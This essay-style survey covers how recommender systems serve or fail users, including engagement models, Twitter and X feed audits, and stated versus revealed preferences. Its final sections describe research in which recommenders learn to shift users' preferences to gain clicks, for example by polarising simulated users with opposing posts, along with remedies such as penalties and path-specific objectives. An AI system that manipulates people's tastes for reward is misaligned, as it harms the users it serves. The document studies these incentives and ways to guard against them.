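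The strongest argument for accuracy as a standard is that it avoids paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A company that predicts what Ana will watch does not have to decide what she ought to watch. If it hid videos it considered bad for her, it would be using its power to impose its view of a good life on a great many people. That view might be wrong, since watching an hour of baking disaster videos is a reasonable way to spend an evening. Critics of engagement sometimes underestimate the danger of paternalism.

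But predicting behaviour is not neutral, because someone has to choose which behaviour to reward, for example by setting the weights on likes and replies. A recommender can also depart from accurate prediction without overriding a user's choices. If Ana asks the app to stop at eleven and it does, it is acting on her decision. Ignoring her request because she usually keeps watching would respect her less. The objection is strongest against applying a well-being standard to people who disagree with it, and weakest against using goals that people have set for themselves and can change.

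### Evaluating the benefit to users

Recent work tries to measure benefit more directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems*, call for measures of satisfaction, trust and emotion in addition to clicks. Questionnaires can cover some of this. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe a framework in which users are asked how good the recommendations seemed and how confident they were in their decisions. Their answers can show that they clicked without being satisfied, but users cannot report on options they never saw.

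Uğurel and Yabe go further and define benefit mathematically, for systems that suggest places to visit. The net utility of a visit is the benefit of the activity minus the cost of getting there, plus a random term. They propose two rules for deciding whether to make a suggestion:

- Recommend only if the probability that net utility is at least zero exceeds a threshold, α.
- Recommend only if expected regret is below a tolerance, where regret is the utility of the best available option minus that of the recommended one.

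Suppose a restaurant across town has an expected benefit of 10 and a travel cost of 8, while a nearby café has a benefit of 6 and a cost of 1. A system that ignores travel would recommend the restaurant, even though the restaurant's net utility is 2 and the café's is 5. If the uncertainty in each net utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, the restaurant has a 69% chance of being worth the trip and the café 89%. With α at 80%, only the café qualifies. Ignoring uncertainty, the restaurant's regret is 3, so it could pass the probability rule with a lower α and still fail the regret rule.

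If no option qualifies, the system can make no suggestion and let people choose for themselves. This is less paternalistic than blocking an option, but an accuracy score over a fixed number of recommendations does not count this as a success. Uğurel and Yabe describe the regret rule as a comparison with what people would have found on their own, but their formula is stricter because it uses the best option in the whole set, which a person might never find without a recommender.

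The rules were tested only on simulated travellers, because nobody can observe what the same person would have experienced without the recommendation. A simulation can measure how the rules perform if its assumptions about utility are right, but it cannot test those assumptions. A real system would also have to estimate people's preferences from the incomplete data usually available.

A field experiment can measure average differences between real groups. Uğurel and Yabe cite one by Donnelly and colleagues that estimated consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay. Personalised rankings produced substantially more surplus than showing everyone the same bestsellers, although the gains were uneven. This estimate is better evidence of benefit than a click rate, but economists usually estimate consumer surplus from what people choose. If a ranking tempts Ana into buying a bread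 machine she never uses, the estimate may still count the purchase as a gain.

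## Where engagement and users' own judgements diverge

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which a platform can make users worse off even though its only goal is to make them happy. The model deliberately leaves out profit. The platform cannot observe happiness, so it relies on how long people stay. The model applies to evenings like Ana's, when she meant to be asleep by eleven but watched baking disasters until 11:40, and the app's log recorded a long session.

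### A user in two minds

The user in the model combines two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead and knows how visits to the app usually turn out. Four quantities determine what happens:

- Value, v̄, is what an average item is worth to system 2 while it is still interested.
- Span, q, is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
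- Moreishness, p, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item, whatever system 2 would prefer.
- The outside option, W, is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else.

A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user watches one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The sum 1 + q + q² + … equals 1/(1 − q), and each of these items brings a net gain of v̄ − W. Eventually system 2 has had enough, but the user leaves only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. The expected number of extra items is p + p² + p³ + …, or p/(1 − p). Each of them is worth nothing to system 2 and costs W. Adding the phases gives:

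expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, system 2 sees this coming and does not open the app at all, so both quantities are zero.

Suppose an average video is worth 1.5 to Ana and her outside option is worth 1. Here are four versions of her app:

| Version | p | q | Videos per session | Utility per session |
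|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| More moreish videos | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Videos that hold her interest longer | 0.5 | 0.923 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Even more moreish videos | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The more moreish version would do well in an A/B test, since it lengthens sessions by 27%. But Ana's utility falls by three-quarters, because she still wants ten videos and now watches fourteen instead of eleven. The version that holds her interest produces sessions of the same length but leaves her better off than before. The company therefore cannot tell from session length alone which version it has built.

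The last row shows what Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". As p rises, sessions get longer until p reaches about 0.83, where Ana watches 15 videos on average and gains nothing. Beyond that point she stops visiting. A company tracking only session length would see it improve steadily until she suddenly left. This could explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

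Moreishness is not always bad for the user, since content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of a video is 1.5 when p is zero and rises by the same amount as p. With q at 0.9, Ana's utility rises from 5 to a peak of 9.7, when p is about 0.68 and she watches 12 videos. Engagement is a good guide to her utility only up to that peak. A company that keeps raising engagement past it can get her to watch 24 videos, by which time her utility has fallen to zero.

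### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must be more moreish than the content that is best for them, have a longer span and a lower value, or both. The second case does not require impulsiveness. For example, a series of ten instructional videos can have a long span and a low value if one short video would have answered the user's question.

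They also proved that maximising engagement is nearly optimal when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. If moreishness never exceeds α and every value lies within β of v₀, then

loss of utility ≤ 2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the expected length of the session that would be best for the user. Suppose that session has ten videos and is worth about 5 to Ana. With α at 0.05, β at 0.01 and v₀ at 1.5, maximising engagement costs her at most 0.28. With α at 0.8 the limit is 6.2, which is more than the whole session is worth, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

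A company does not know these quantities, but it could estimate some of them by asking users. If Ana says she wanted to watch ten videos but she watched fourteen according to the log, the four extra videos imply that p is 0.8. Minimising regretted use would be a poor goal by itself, because people who don't use the service at all have no regretted use.

A company could also survey people after sessions of different lengths. When p and q are equal, each additional video in a session is equally likely to belong to either phase, so on average it adds half of v̄ to utility and subtracts W. Longer sessions therefore have higher utility only if v̄ is more than twice W. If p is higher than q, long sessions are mostly evidence of impulse, and utility falls beyond some length. Ratings that rise with session length and then drop would suggest content that is valuable but very moreish.

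Whether a remedy helps also depends on the content. Suppose the app replaces one video in ten with a break reminder that lasts as long as a video, has no value or moreishness, and leaves system 2's interest intact. This raises Ana's utility from 1 to 1.3 in the more moreish version of the app, but lowers it from 4 to 3.1 in the original version, because the reminders use up time and there was little overuse to prevent.

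The model is highly simplified. Items do not get better or worse during a session, and watching today does not change what the user wants tomorrow, so the model does not describe addiction. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. Someone who thinks Ana judges as well at half past eleven as at half past ten would divide the phases differently. Most importantly, the model shows what can happen but does not measure how often it does.

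### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for a gap between engagement and users' own judgements on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used the site at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, hiding the page while it did so. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each of the roughly twenty tweets in random order.

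Participants rated the algorithm's tweets as expressing more anger than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations on average. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75. Partisanship and hostility towards the other political side (out-group animosity) were each 0.24 standard deviations higher in the algorithm's tweets. After reading these tweets, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08).

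Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms partly on whether people come back. Readers did report more happiness (+0.12), but also more anger (+0.27), anxiety (+0.12) and sadness (+0.09), because the algorithm had selected tweets that provoked strong reactions, both positive and negative.

The survey also asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. They rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets. The audit therefore suggests that the algorithm did modestly better than chronological order on most subjects and worse on politics, not that people disliked the algorithmic feed as a whole.

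Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic timeline. By revealed preference, users favoured the algorithm, but they rated it only slightly better overall and worse on politics.

The comparison with the chronological timeline partly controls for which accounts people choose to follow. Without it, an audit might find only that people who like angry politics follow angry accounts. The control is imperfect because the algorithm also influences whom people follow. The sample was younger and more Democratic (56% compared with 43%) than Twitter's users in a national survey. Milli and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label the tweets' emotion, partisanship and hostility, and got broadly the same results, so readers' own political bias is unlikely to explain them.

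Participants' reported feelings about opponents were reactions to single tweets. Separate experiments have tested whether a feed changes political attitudes over weeks or months.

### A timeline built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a different feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's timeline, and it left readers happier. Some of this improvement follows from the method, because the same people supplied the scores and the emotional ratings in one sitting. Removing tweets they disliked was almost bound to remove tweets that made them feel bad.

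The political results were less encouraging. The simulated feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Its tweets were less hostile towards the reader's own side, but about as hostile towards the other side. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore show them more of what they already agree with. The simulated feed's effect on how readers felt about either side did not differ significantly from the algorithm's.

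It is too early to conclude that ranking tweets by users' stated preferences would show them more from their own side. The simulation by Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. The pool may have contained few civil posts from opponents that readers might have welcomed. Milli and colleagues also found that breaking ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, instead of at random, greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

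The result also depends on which groups are involved. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Favouring one's own race or religion may be largely automatic, something people correct when they think about it, while many people favour their own political side deliberately.

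### Values and replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a broader measure of what people care about. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts each person followed and recorded which of those posts appeared in their For You feed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

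From this the researchers estimated how much the algorithm amplified each value, meaning how much more likely a post from a followed account was to reach the For You feed if it expressed that value. They compared the result with people's own priorities using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau but is calculated differently:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings. Suppose there were only four values, and Ana ranked them caring, tradition, hedonism, dominance, from most to least important. If the feed amplified tradition most, then hedonism, dominance and finally caring, the differences would be 3 for caring and 1 for each of the others. Their squares add up to 12, so ρ would be 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. The correlation is negative even though the feed keeps tradition, hedonism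 and dominance in Ana's order, because it puts her most important value last.

The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. The values that the algorithm amplified had an average correlation of −0.150 with people's own (95% CI −0.169 to −0.132). The average was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues repeated the study and again found a clear gap between the parties, with −0.199 for Democrats and a slightly positive 0.037 for Republicans. The evidence that the feed works against users' values is therefore much stronger for Democrats than for Republicans.

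The algorithm favoured posts about following rules, the security of society and tradition. It demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. Participants had some sense of the difference between the parties, as Republicans thought the feed matched their values better than Democrats thought it matched theirs. But people in both parties overestimated the match.

To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues looked at what people did in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values. The average correlation for likes was 0.254 among Democrats and 0.222 among Republicans, and for reposts it was 0.408 and 0.284. For replies, it was slightly negative among Democrats (−0.070) and slightly positive among Republicans (0.056). Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they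 object to and that the algorithm then learns to show them more such posts, which draw further replies.

Replies can have a large influence on X's ranking even though they were only 6.8% of the recorded engagements, because X gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, as in one account of the 2023 code, and every other engagement counts as one like, replies make up two-thirds of the weighted total. At the tenfold ratio in the code X published in August 2026, they make up 42%.

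This makes the explanation plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The engagement data covered 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and only about 65 of these were replies. People also posted those replies after the researchers had collected the feeds, so at best the replies reflect earlier habits that the algorithm might have learned from. Among Republicans, likes, reposts and replies all matched people's values on average, so these replies do not explain the slightly negative figure that the main study found for Republicans.

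Popularity could explain some of the difference between the parties. The posts that drew the most engagement across X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so an algorithm that favours popular posts would produce a partisan gap even if nobody replied in anger. Epstein and colleagues say their proposed mechanism still needs a causal test. Changing the weight the algorithm gives to replies, for a random group of users, would provide one.

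Likes and reposts made up about 93% of the engagements in the study, and they went mainly to posts that matched users' values. Stanford HAI therefore overstates the finding when it says in its summary that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that X did not respond to a request for comment. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, accepted much of the diagnosis when he explained the company's July change to the reply weights. The study's data are from 2024, so they cannot show whether that change worked. Bier also said the algorithm no longer favoured replies, but the August code still gave replies a much larger basic weight than likes.

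Epstein and colleagues did not ask people whether they wanted to see the posts, so a mismatch in values does not show that users were dissatisfied. A nurse who puts caring first may use X to follow football or to keep an eye on politicians she distrusts. Epstein told 404 Media that many people probably want to see a diverse range of posts, a preference that is not one of the 19 values. He also called a feed in which everything agreed with the user's values "a very scary and dark reality". Feeds ranked by stated values need to allow for users who also want posts that don't match those values.

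### How far to trust what people say

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than survey answers. Answers can be unreliable for several reasons, which would distort the results in different ways.

Careless answers are the less serious problem for the Twitter audit. Participants rated about twenty tweets each, and some probably got tired, although the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. If half of the answers were random, the measured difference between the timelines would be about half the true difference. Carelessness would therefore tend to hide a difference and would be unlikely to create one.

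Users' wish to look good could create a gap between engagement and their ratings. If people enjoy angry political tweets but are embarrassed to say so, they would rate the algorithm's political choices lower because it selects more of these tweets. The audit cannot rule this out. However, embarrassment does not easily explain why the simulated timeline kept hostility towards people's opponents at about the same level, since participants who wanted to look fair-minded would presumably have rejected those tweets too.

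Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to make it less likely that participants would give answers that flattered themselves. They studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each participant first had a minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight news posts, reacting as they naturally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show how much of such content they wanted in their ideal feed. Participants had to choose between posts because a coin given to a science article could not also go to gossip. They engaged with low-quality sources about as much as with high-quality ones, but gave significantly more coins to the high-quality ones.

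In interviews by Kim and colleagues, participants chose an imaginary liberal activist, undecided 18-year-old or young conservative and designed a news feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers reasoned that people would be more candid about someone else's feed than about their own. Participants favoured trustworthy sources, and on average their feeds resembled an engagement ranking even less than a random selection did. Most preferred their own versions, and one called the engagement-ranked feed a "war zone".

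People designing a feed for an imaginary 18-year-old may include a more balanced mix of news than they would choose for themselves. This may be why the designed feeds contained about as many opposing views as the engagement-ranked one, while the timelines simulated from Twitter users' own preferences contained fewer posts from opponents. The feed-design study also started with a politically balanced pool of posts, and its engagement ranking used total reactions on Facebook, so it was not personalised.

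The study cannot show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded four people who did not have one. It is useful for its participants' explanations. One participant had liked a single conspiracy post and then received many more. Another thought that people might feel liberal on some days and something else on others, so any fixed statement of their preferences would go out of date.

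Four of the 20 participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately because they were thinking like a company and wanted to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but did not know which news outlets were reliable, so a feed that followed their choices post by post would not have given them what they said they wanted.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more. After the ones based on their ideal preferences, they felt that they had spent their time better and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. The recommendations a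 person enjoys more can therefore differ from the ones that leave them feeling better off, even when both measures come from that person's own answers. Willingness to pay is harder to dismiss as a flattering answer, but people may say they would pay and then not do so.

Companies have better evidence on whether users answer surveys sincerely, since they can observe who returns. According to Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can improve retention. If so, the answers contain information about later behaviour that is missing from clicks and likes, which would be surprising if people were only trying to look good.

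In YouGov's 2026 poll *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. This seems to count against the view that algorithmic feeds mainly trap people, since those who spend the most time with them might then be expected to object the most.

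Age explains at least part of the pattern. In a January 2025 YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. If young people are also the heaviest users, heavy use may have little to do with the preference. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests instead that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it. Support for algorithmic feeds among under-30s does seem to have grown, from 38% in March 2023, but separate polls cannot show whether using the feeds caused the change.

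Under the model of the divided user, a poll of current heavy users may also include many satisfied people and miss the most dissatisfied, who have already quit. Some people have long sessions because their interest lasts, and they gain a lot from them, so they use the app heavily and approve of it. Others have long sessions because the content is moreish, and those who lose most from it eventually stop visiting. Following the same people over time, and asking those who quit as well as those who stay, would help to separate this explanation from changing tastes.

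## How a recommender can gain by changing its users

If the videos people watch change what they want, a recommender can earn more reward either by finding videos that suit a user's current tastes or by showing videos that make those tastes easier to satisfy.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the central passage. Russell considers an algorithm designed to maximise clicks. One might expect it to present items that the user likes to click on, but Russell's answer is that it should "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The argument has four premises:

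1. The system's reward depends on what users do later, as well as on what they do now.
2. What users see changes what they want.
3. Some preferences bring in more reward than others, because people who have them are easier to predict or satisfy.
4. The system can find policies that raise its total reward over many steps.

The system will therefore tend to learn a policy that moves users towards the more rewarding preferences, as long as the later gain exceeds the reward it gives up along the way. It can do this without a concept of politics or an intention to radicalise anyone. The more rewarding preferences don't have to be extreme, either. As Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper on preference shifts, a platform might simply have more content for some tastes than for others.

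### From recommendation to opinion to reward

A causal influence diagram uses arrows to show which quantities in a decision problem can affect which others. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards, and circles for other facts about the situation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans drew such a diagram for news and social media. In it, A is a recommendation, S is the system's record of the user's clicks, and R is the reward. They added θ, the user's interests and opinions, which the record does not contain. A recommendation at time t can lead to reward directly, through the user's response to it:

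Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ

It can also do so by changing the user's opinions:

Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

The app can earn reward directly by recommending a video that Ana clicks on. It can also earn reward indirectly, if the video changes Ana's interests in a way that makes her more likely to click on the next one. The designers want the system to earn its reward directly, but each click adds 1 to the reward in both cases.

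A path through θ makes an instrumental control incentive possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains this as an incentive that exists when, if the agent could choose its effect on one quantity separately from its effects on everything else, the choice would matter. For Ana's app, the choice would matter if some other set of tastes led to more clicks. The diagram can rule out an incentive, since there is none without a path from the decision to the reward through that quantity. But it can't show that tampering would increase the reward, because an arrow from recommendations to opinions doesn't give the size or direction of the effect.

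Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between a system that could learn user tampering and one that exploits it. A system exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Changes that are only a side effect don't count. For example, if Ana takes up baking because the app showed her a bread video that she was likely to click on anyway, the app has changed her without tampering.

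### Learning to polarise simulated users

To test whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts in a row. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender earns a reward of 1 for each click. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The "moderate left" user starts at 30% for left-wing posts, 25% for centrist ones and 10% for right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user starts at 40% for centrist posts and 20% for the rest.

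The simulation has one rule for changing users' opinions. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75%. The reverse applies to right-wing users, and centrists do not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, but they stress that the rule is greatly simplified.

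Tampering can increase clicks under this rule. Suppose the factor is always 1.1. If the strong-left user sees 30 left-wing posts, the expected total is 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If the first seven posts are right-wing instead, they bring only 0.7 expected clicks, but they raise the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post to the 75% maximum. The other 23 posts, all left-wing, then bring 17.25 expected clicks, for a total of 17.95. With only eight posts to show, starting with even one right-wing post would lower the expected total.

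Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The state recorded only how many posts from each source the user had seen and clicked on. The discount factor was 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones. They then ran the learned policy 10,000 times with each user.

With left-wing users, the recommender showed left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed what kind of user it had. It showed mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter, although they got few clicks, and mainly left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users and mostly showed centrist posts to the centrist user. The same three phases appeared with four users who were not part of the training.

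Kasirzadeh and Evans chose this form of Q-learning over the deep-learning versions used at industrial scale because it provably converges on the best policy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that tampering was the best policy in this small simulated world, but not that a large commercial system would learn to tamper.

A cruder policy earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then used only the one with the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a recommender can do about as well without exploiting tampering. But about three of the ten random posts would have come from the opposing side, so the cruder policy also polarised users somewhat, by accident.

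### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 that, before deploying a new recommender, companies estimate how it would change its users. They start with the network described earlier, which infers a user's current preferences from past slates and choices. The new recommender produces a slate, the network predicts what the user would choose, and the program adds both to the user's history and repeats. Many runs give a forecast of how the user's preferences would develop.

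The company also has to decide which changes are acceptable. Instead of defining a good change, Carroll and colleagues specify "safe shifts" that they are fairly willing to trust, and penalise departures from them. They use two. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if the user saw random slates, which stands in for how preferences would develop without a recommender. The new objective is

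score = Σ [r(uₜ) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(uₜʳᵃⁿᵈ)]

Here r(u) is the value, under preferences u, of the item the user chose at time t. Here u can be the user's current preferences (uₜ), their initial ones (u₀) or the ones they would have developed with random slates (uₜʳᵃⁿᵈ). The ν's set the strength of the penalties, and in the experiments all three terms had equal weight.

Suppose Ana starts with her earlier vector of (0.2, 0.9), which favours informative videos over funny ones. With random slates, she would drift to (0.3, 0.8). One recommender shifts her tastes to (0.9, 0.2) and shows her baking disasters, also at (0.9, 0.2). Another leaves her tastes alone and shows her the bread course, at (0.3, 0.7). Scored by the tastes she has when she sees each video, the disasters get 0.85 and the course gets 0.69, so a system that maximises engagement would change her tastes. The other two terms score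 each video by her earlier tastes and by the tastes she would have had with random slates. With these added, the disasters score 0.85 + 0.36 + 0.43 = 1.64 and the course scores 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.65 = 2.03.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who gradually adopted whichever preferences suited the content they expected to see. Simulated users with certain preferences also made less random choices, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users toward those preferences. The table gives the average total engagement per user, judged by each set of preferences.

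| Preferences used to judge | Myopic | Far-sighted | Myopic, penalised | Far-sighted, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Those random slates would have led to | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but only because it had changed its users. Judged by their initial preferences, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far.

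The penalty raised the far-sighted recommender's score by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. It also reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Few companies would accept a drop that large without a strong reason, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight. The improvement on the other two measures is less surprising, since the penalised recommender was trained to do well on them.

These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A company would have to train on a model of its users instead, so Carroll and colleagues also tried this. The penalised policy again scored far higher when judged by users' initial preferences (5.61 compared with −1.24). But when they used the learned model to evaluate the original far-sighted policy, they estimated its value by initial preferences at 1.28, when the true value was −0.08. The method ranked the policies correctly but underestimated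 the harm done by the worst one.

### Feedback loops that need no planning

A recommender can also change its users without looking ahead. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled a user whose interest in an item rises a little after a click and falls a little when the user sees the item without clicking. In their simulation, a user with an interest of 0 has a 50% chance of clicking, and a user with an interest of 1 has a 73% chance. If each response moves interest by 0.01, an interest that starts at 1 rises by about 0.005 per showing on average, and one that starts at −1 falls by the same amount. Interests therefore tend to drift towards extremes, however the system chooses what to show.

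The choice of recommender does affect how fast this happens. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each showing five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. One knew the user's current interests exactly and always showed the five items that interested the user most. Another planned ahead, choosing the items for which interest would grow fastest, which maximises clicks in the long run. The planning recommender drove interests to extremes fastest by far, and the one that used only current interests was second. Two bandit algorithms, which explore uncertain items, were slower, and random recommendation was slowest. With every method except random recommendation, the user's top interests and the recommendations both quickly narrowed to about five items.

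Random exploration and a steady supply of new items slowed the drift of interests to extremes. When the pool of items grew in proportion to time, the drift stopped under random recommendation and both bandit algorithms. New videos may not stop the drift on a video app, even though thousands arrive every day. If watching them reinforces Ana's interest in a subject, the relevant pool is the set of subjects, which grows much more slowly.

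*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users whose tastes never change, with ten new items arriving at each step. A feedback loop still affects what the users do, because the system retrains on choices that its earlier recommendations influenced. The paper uses the Jaccard index to measure how similar users' choices become. The index is the number of items that two people have both chosen, divided by the number that at least one of them has chosen. If Ana and a neighbour have each watched ten videos and five are the same, the index is 5/15, or 0.33.

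Training the recommenders only once made users' choices slightly too similar, but only temporarily. With retraining at every step, all the methods except random recommendation made choices more alike than ideal recommendations would have, without a corresponding gain in utility. Users whose choices converged most also tended to benefit least from the system.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives the example of a recommender that wrongly infers that two film viewers have the same preferences, because its earlier inferences determined which films it got feedback on. The paper proposes estimating how people would respond if the choice of film did not depend on their past ratings, which resembles the propensity weighting described earlier. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could increase utility and make choices less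 alike. This correction improves the system's estimate of what people want, but it would not stop the drift in Jiang and colleagues' model, where the recommendations themselves change people's tastes.

### Short-sighted learners that act far-sighted

The difference between planning and not planning can be hard to maintain in practice. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies what happens when an algorithm's output changes the data it later receives. A recommender can do this by changing what its users want or who its users are. For example, a news site that favours inflammatory stories may drive away moderate readers. Its predictions then become more accurate because the remaining readers are easier to predict, even if no individual has changed.

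A myopic learner should ignore opportunities to gain by changing its users, since the benefits come later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game that a learner plays against its past self. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds a full point to the next round. A learner that optimizes only for the current round should always defect, and ordinary myopic learners did.

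Adding population-based training changed the results. This method runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners often ended up cooperating, even though each was still set to maximise only its current reward. Those that happened to cooperate earlier had higher scores, so selection favoured them. In another test without selection, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero also mostly cooperated in three of five runs, because the learner's action in each round was correlated with its action in the round before.

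In a simulation of news recommendation, selection among 20 recommenders made users' interests shift sooner, faster and further. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. A company that uses A/B tests to choose between versions of its app could likewise favor versions that slowly change its users, even if each version optimizes only for short-term results.

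### Remedies and their costs

Shortening the planning horizon is the simplest remedy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined when it works in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He objects at first, so the first exposure gives a reward of −100. But that exposure also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one gives a reward of 100. Influencing Bob is the better choice if the system plans for three steps, but not if it plans for one. They also proved that, in a simple class of models where influence is permanent, if influence raises the average long-run reward, it becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough.

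Short horizons have the opposite effect when influencing users increases the system's reward at first but reduces it later. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that plans for one step will show it, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Setting the discount factor to zero also doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, as Krueger and colleagues' tests showed.

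Another approach keeps the long horizon but gives the system no credit for reward it earns by changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what should happen to it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A user's preferences are an example. Their method scores each action by assuming that the delicate part develops as it would under some default, such as random recommendations or no change.

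For the strong-left user, the method could hold the chance of clicking on a left-wing post at 40% when it scores a plan. Opening with seven right-wing posts would then score 0.7 + 23 × 0.4 = 9.9, less than the 12 for showing only left-wing posts. The system no longer gains from tampering, although it still plans for all 30 posts.

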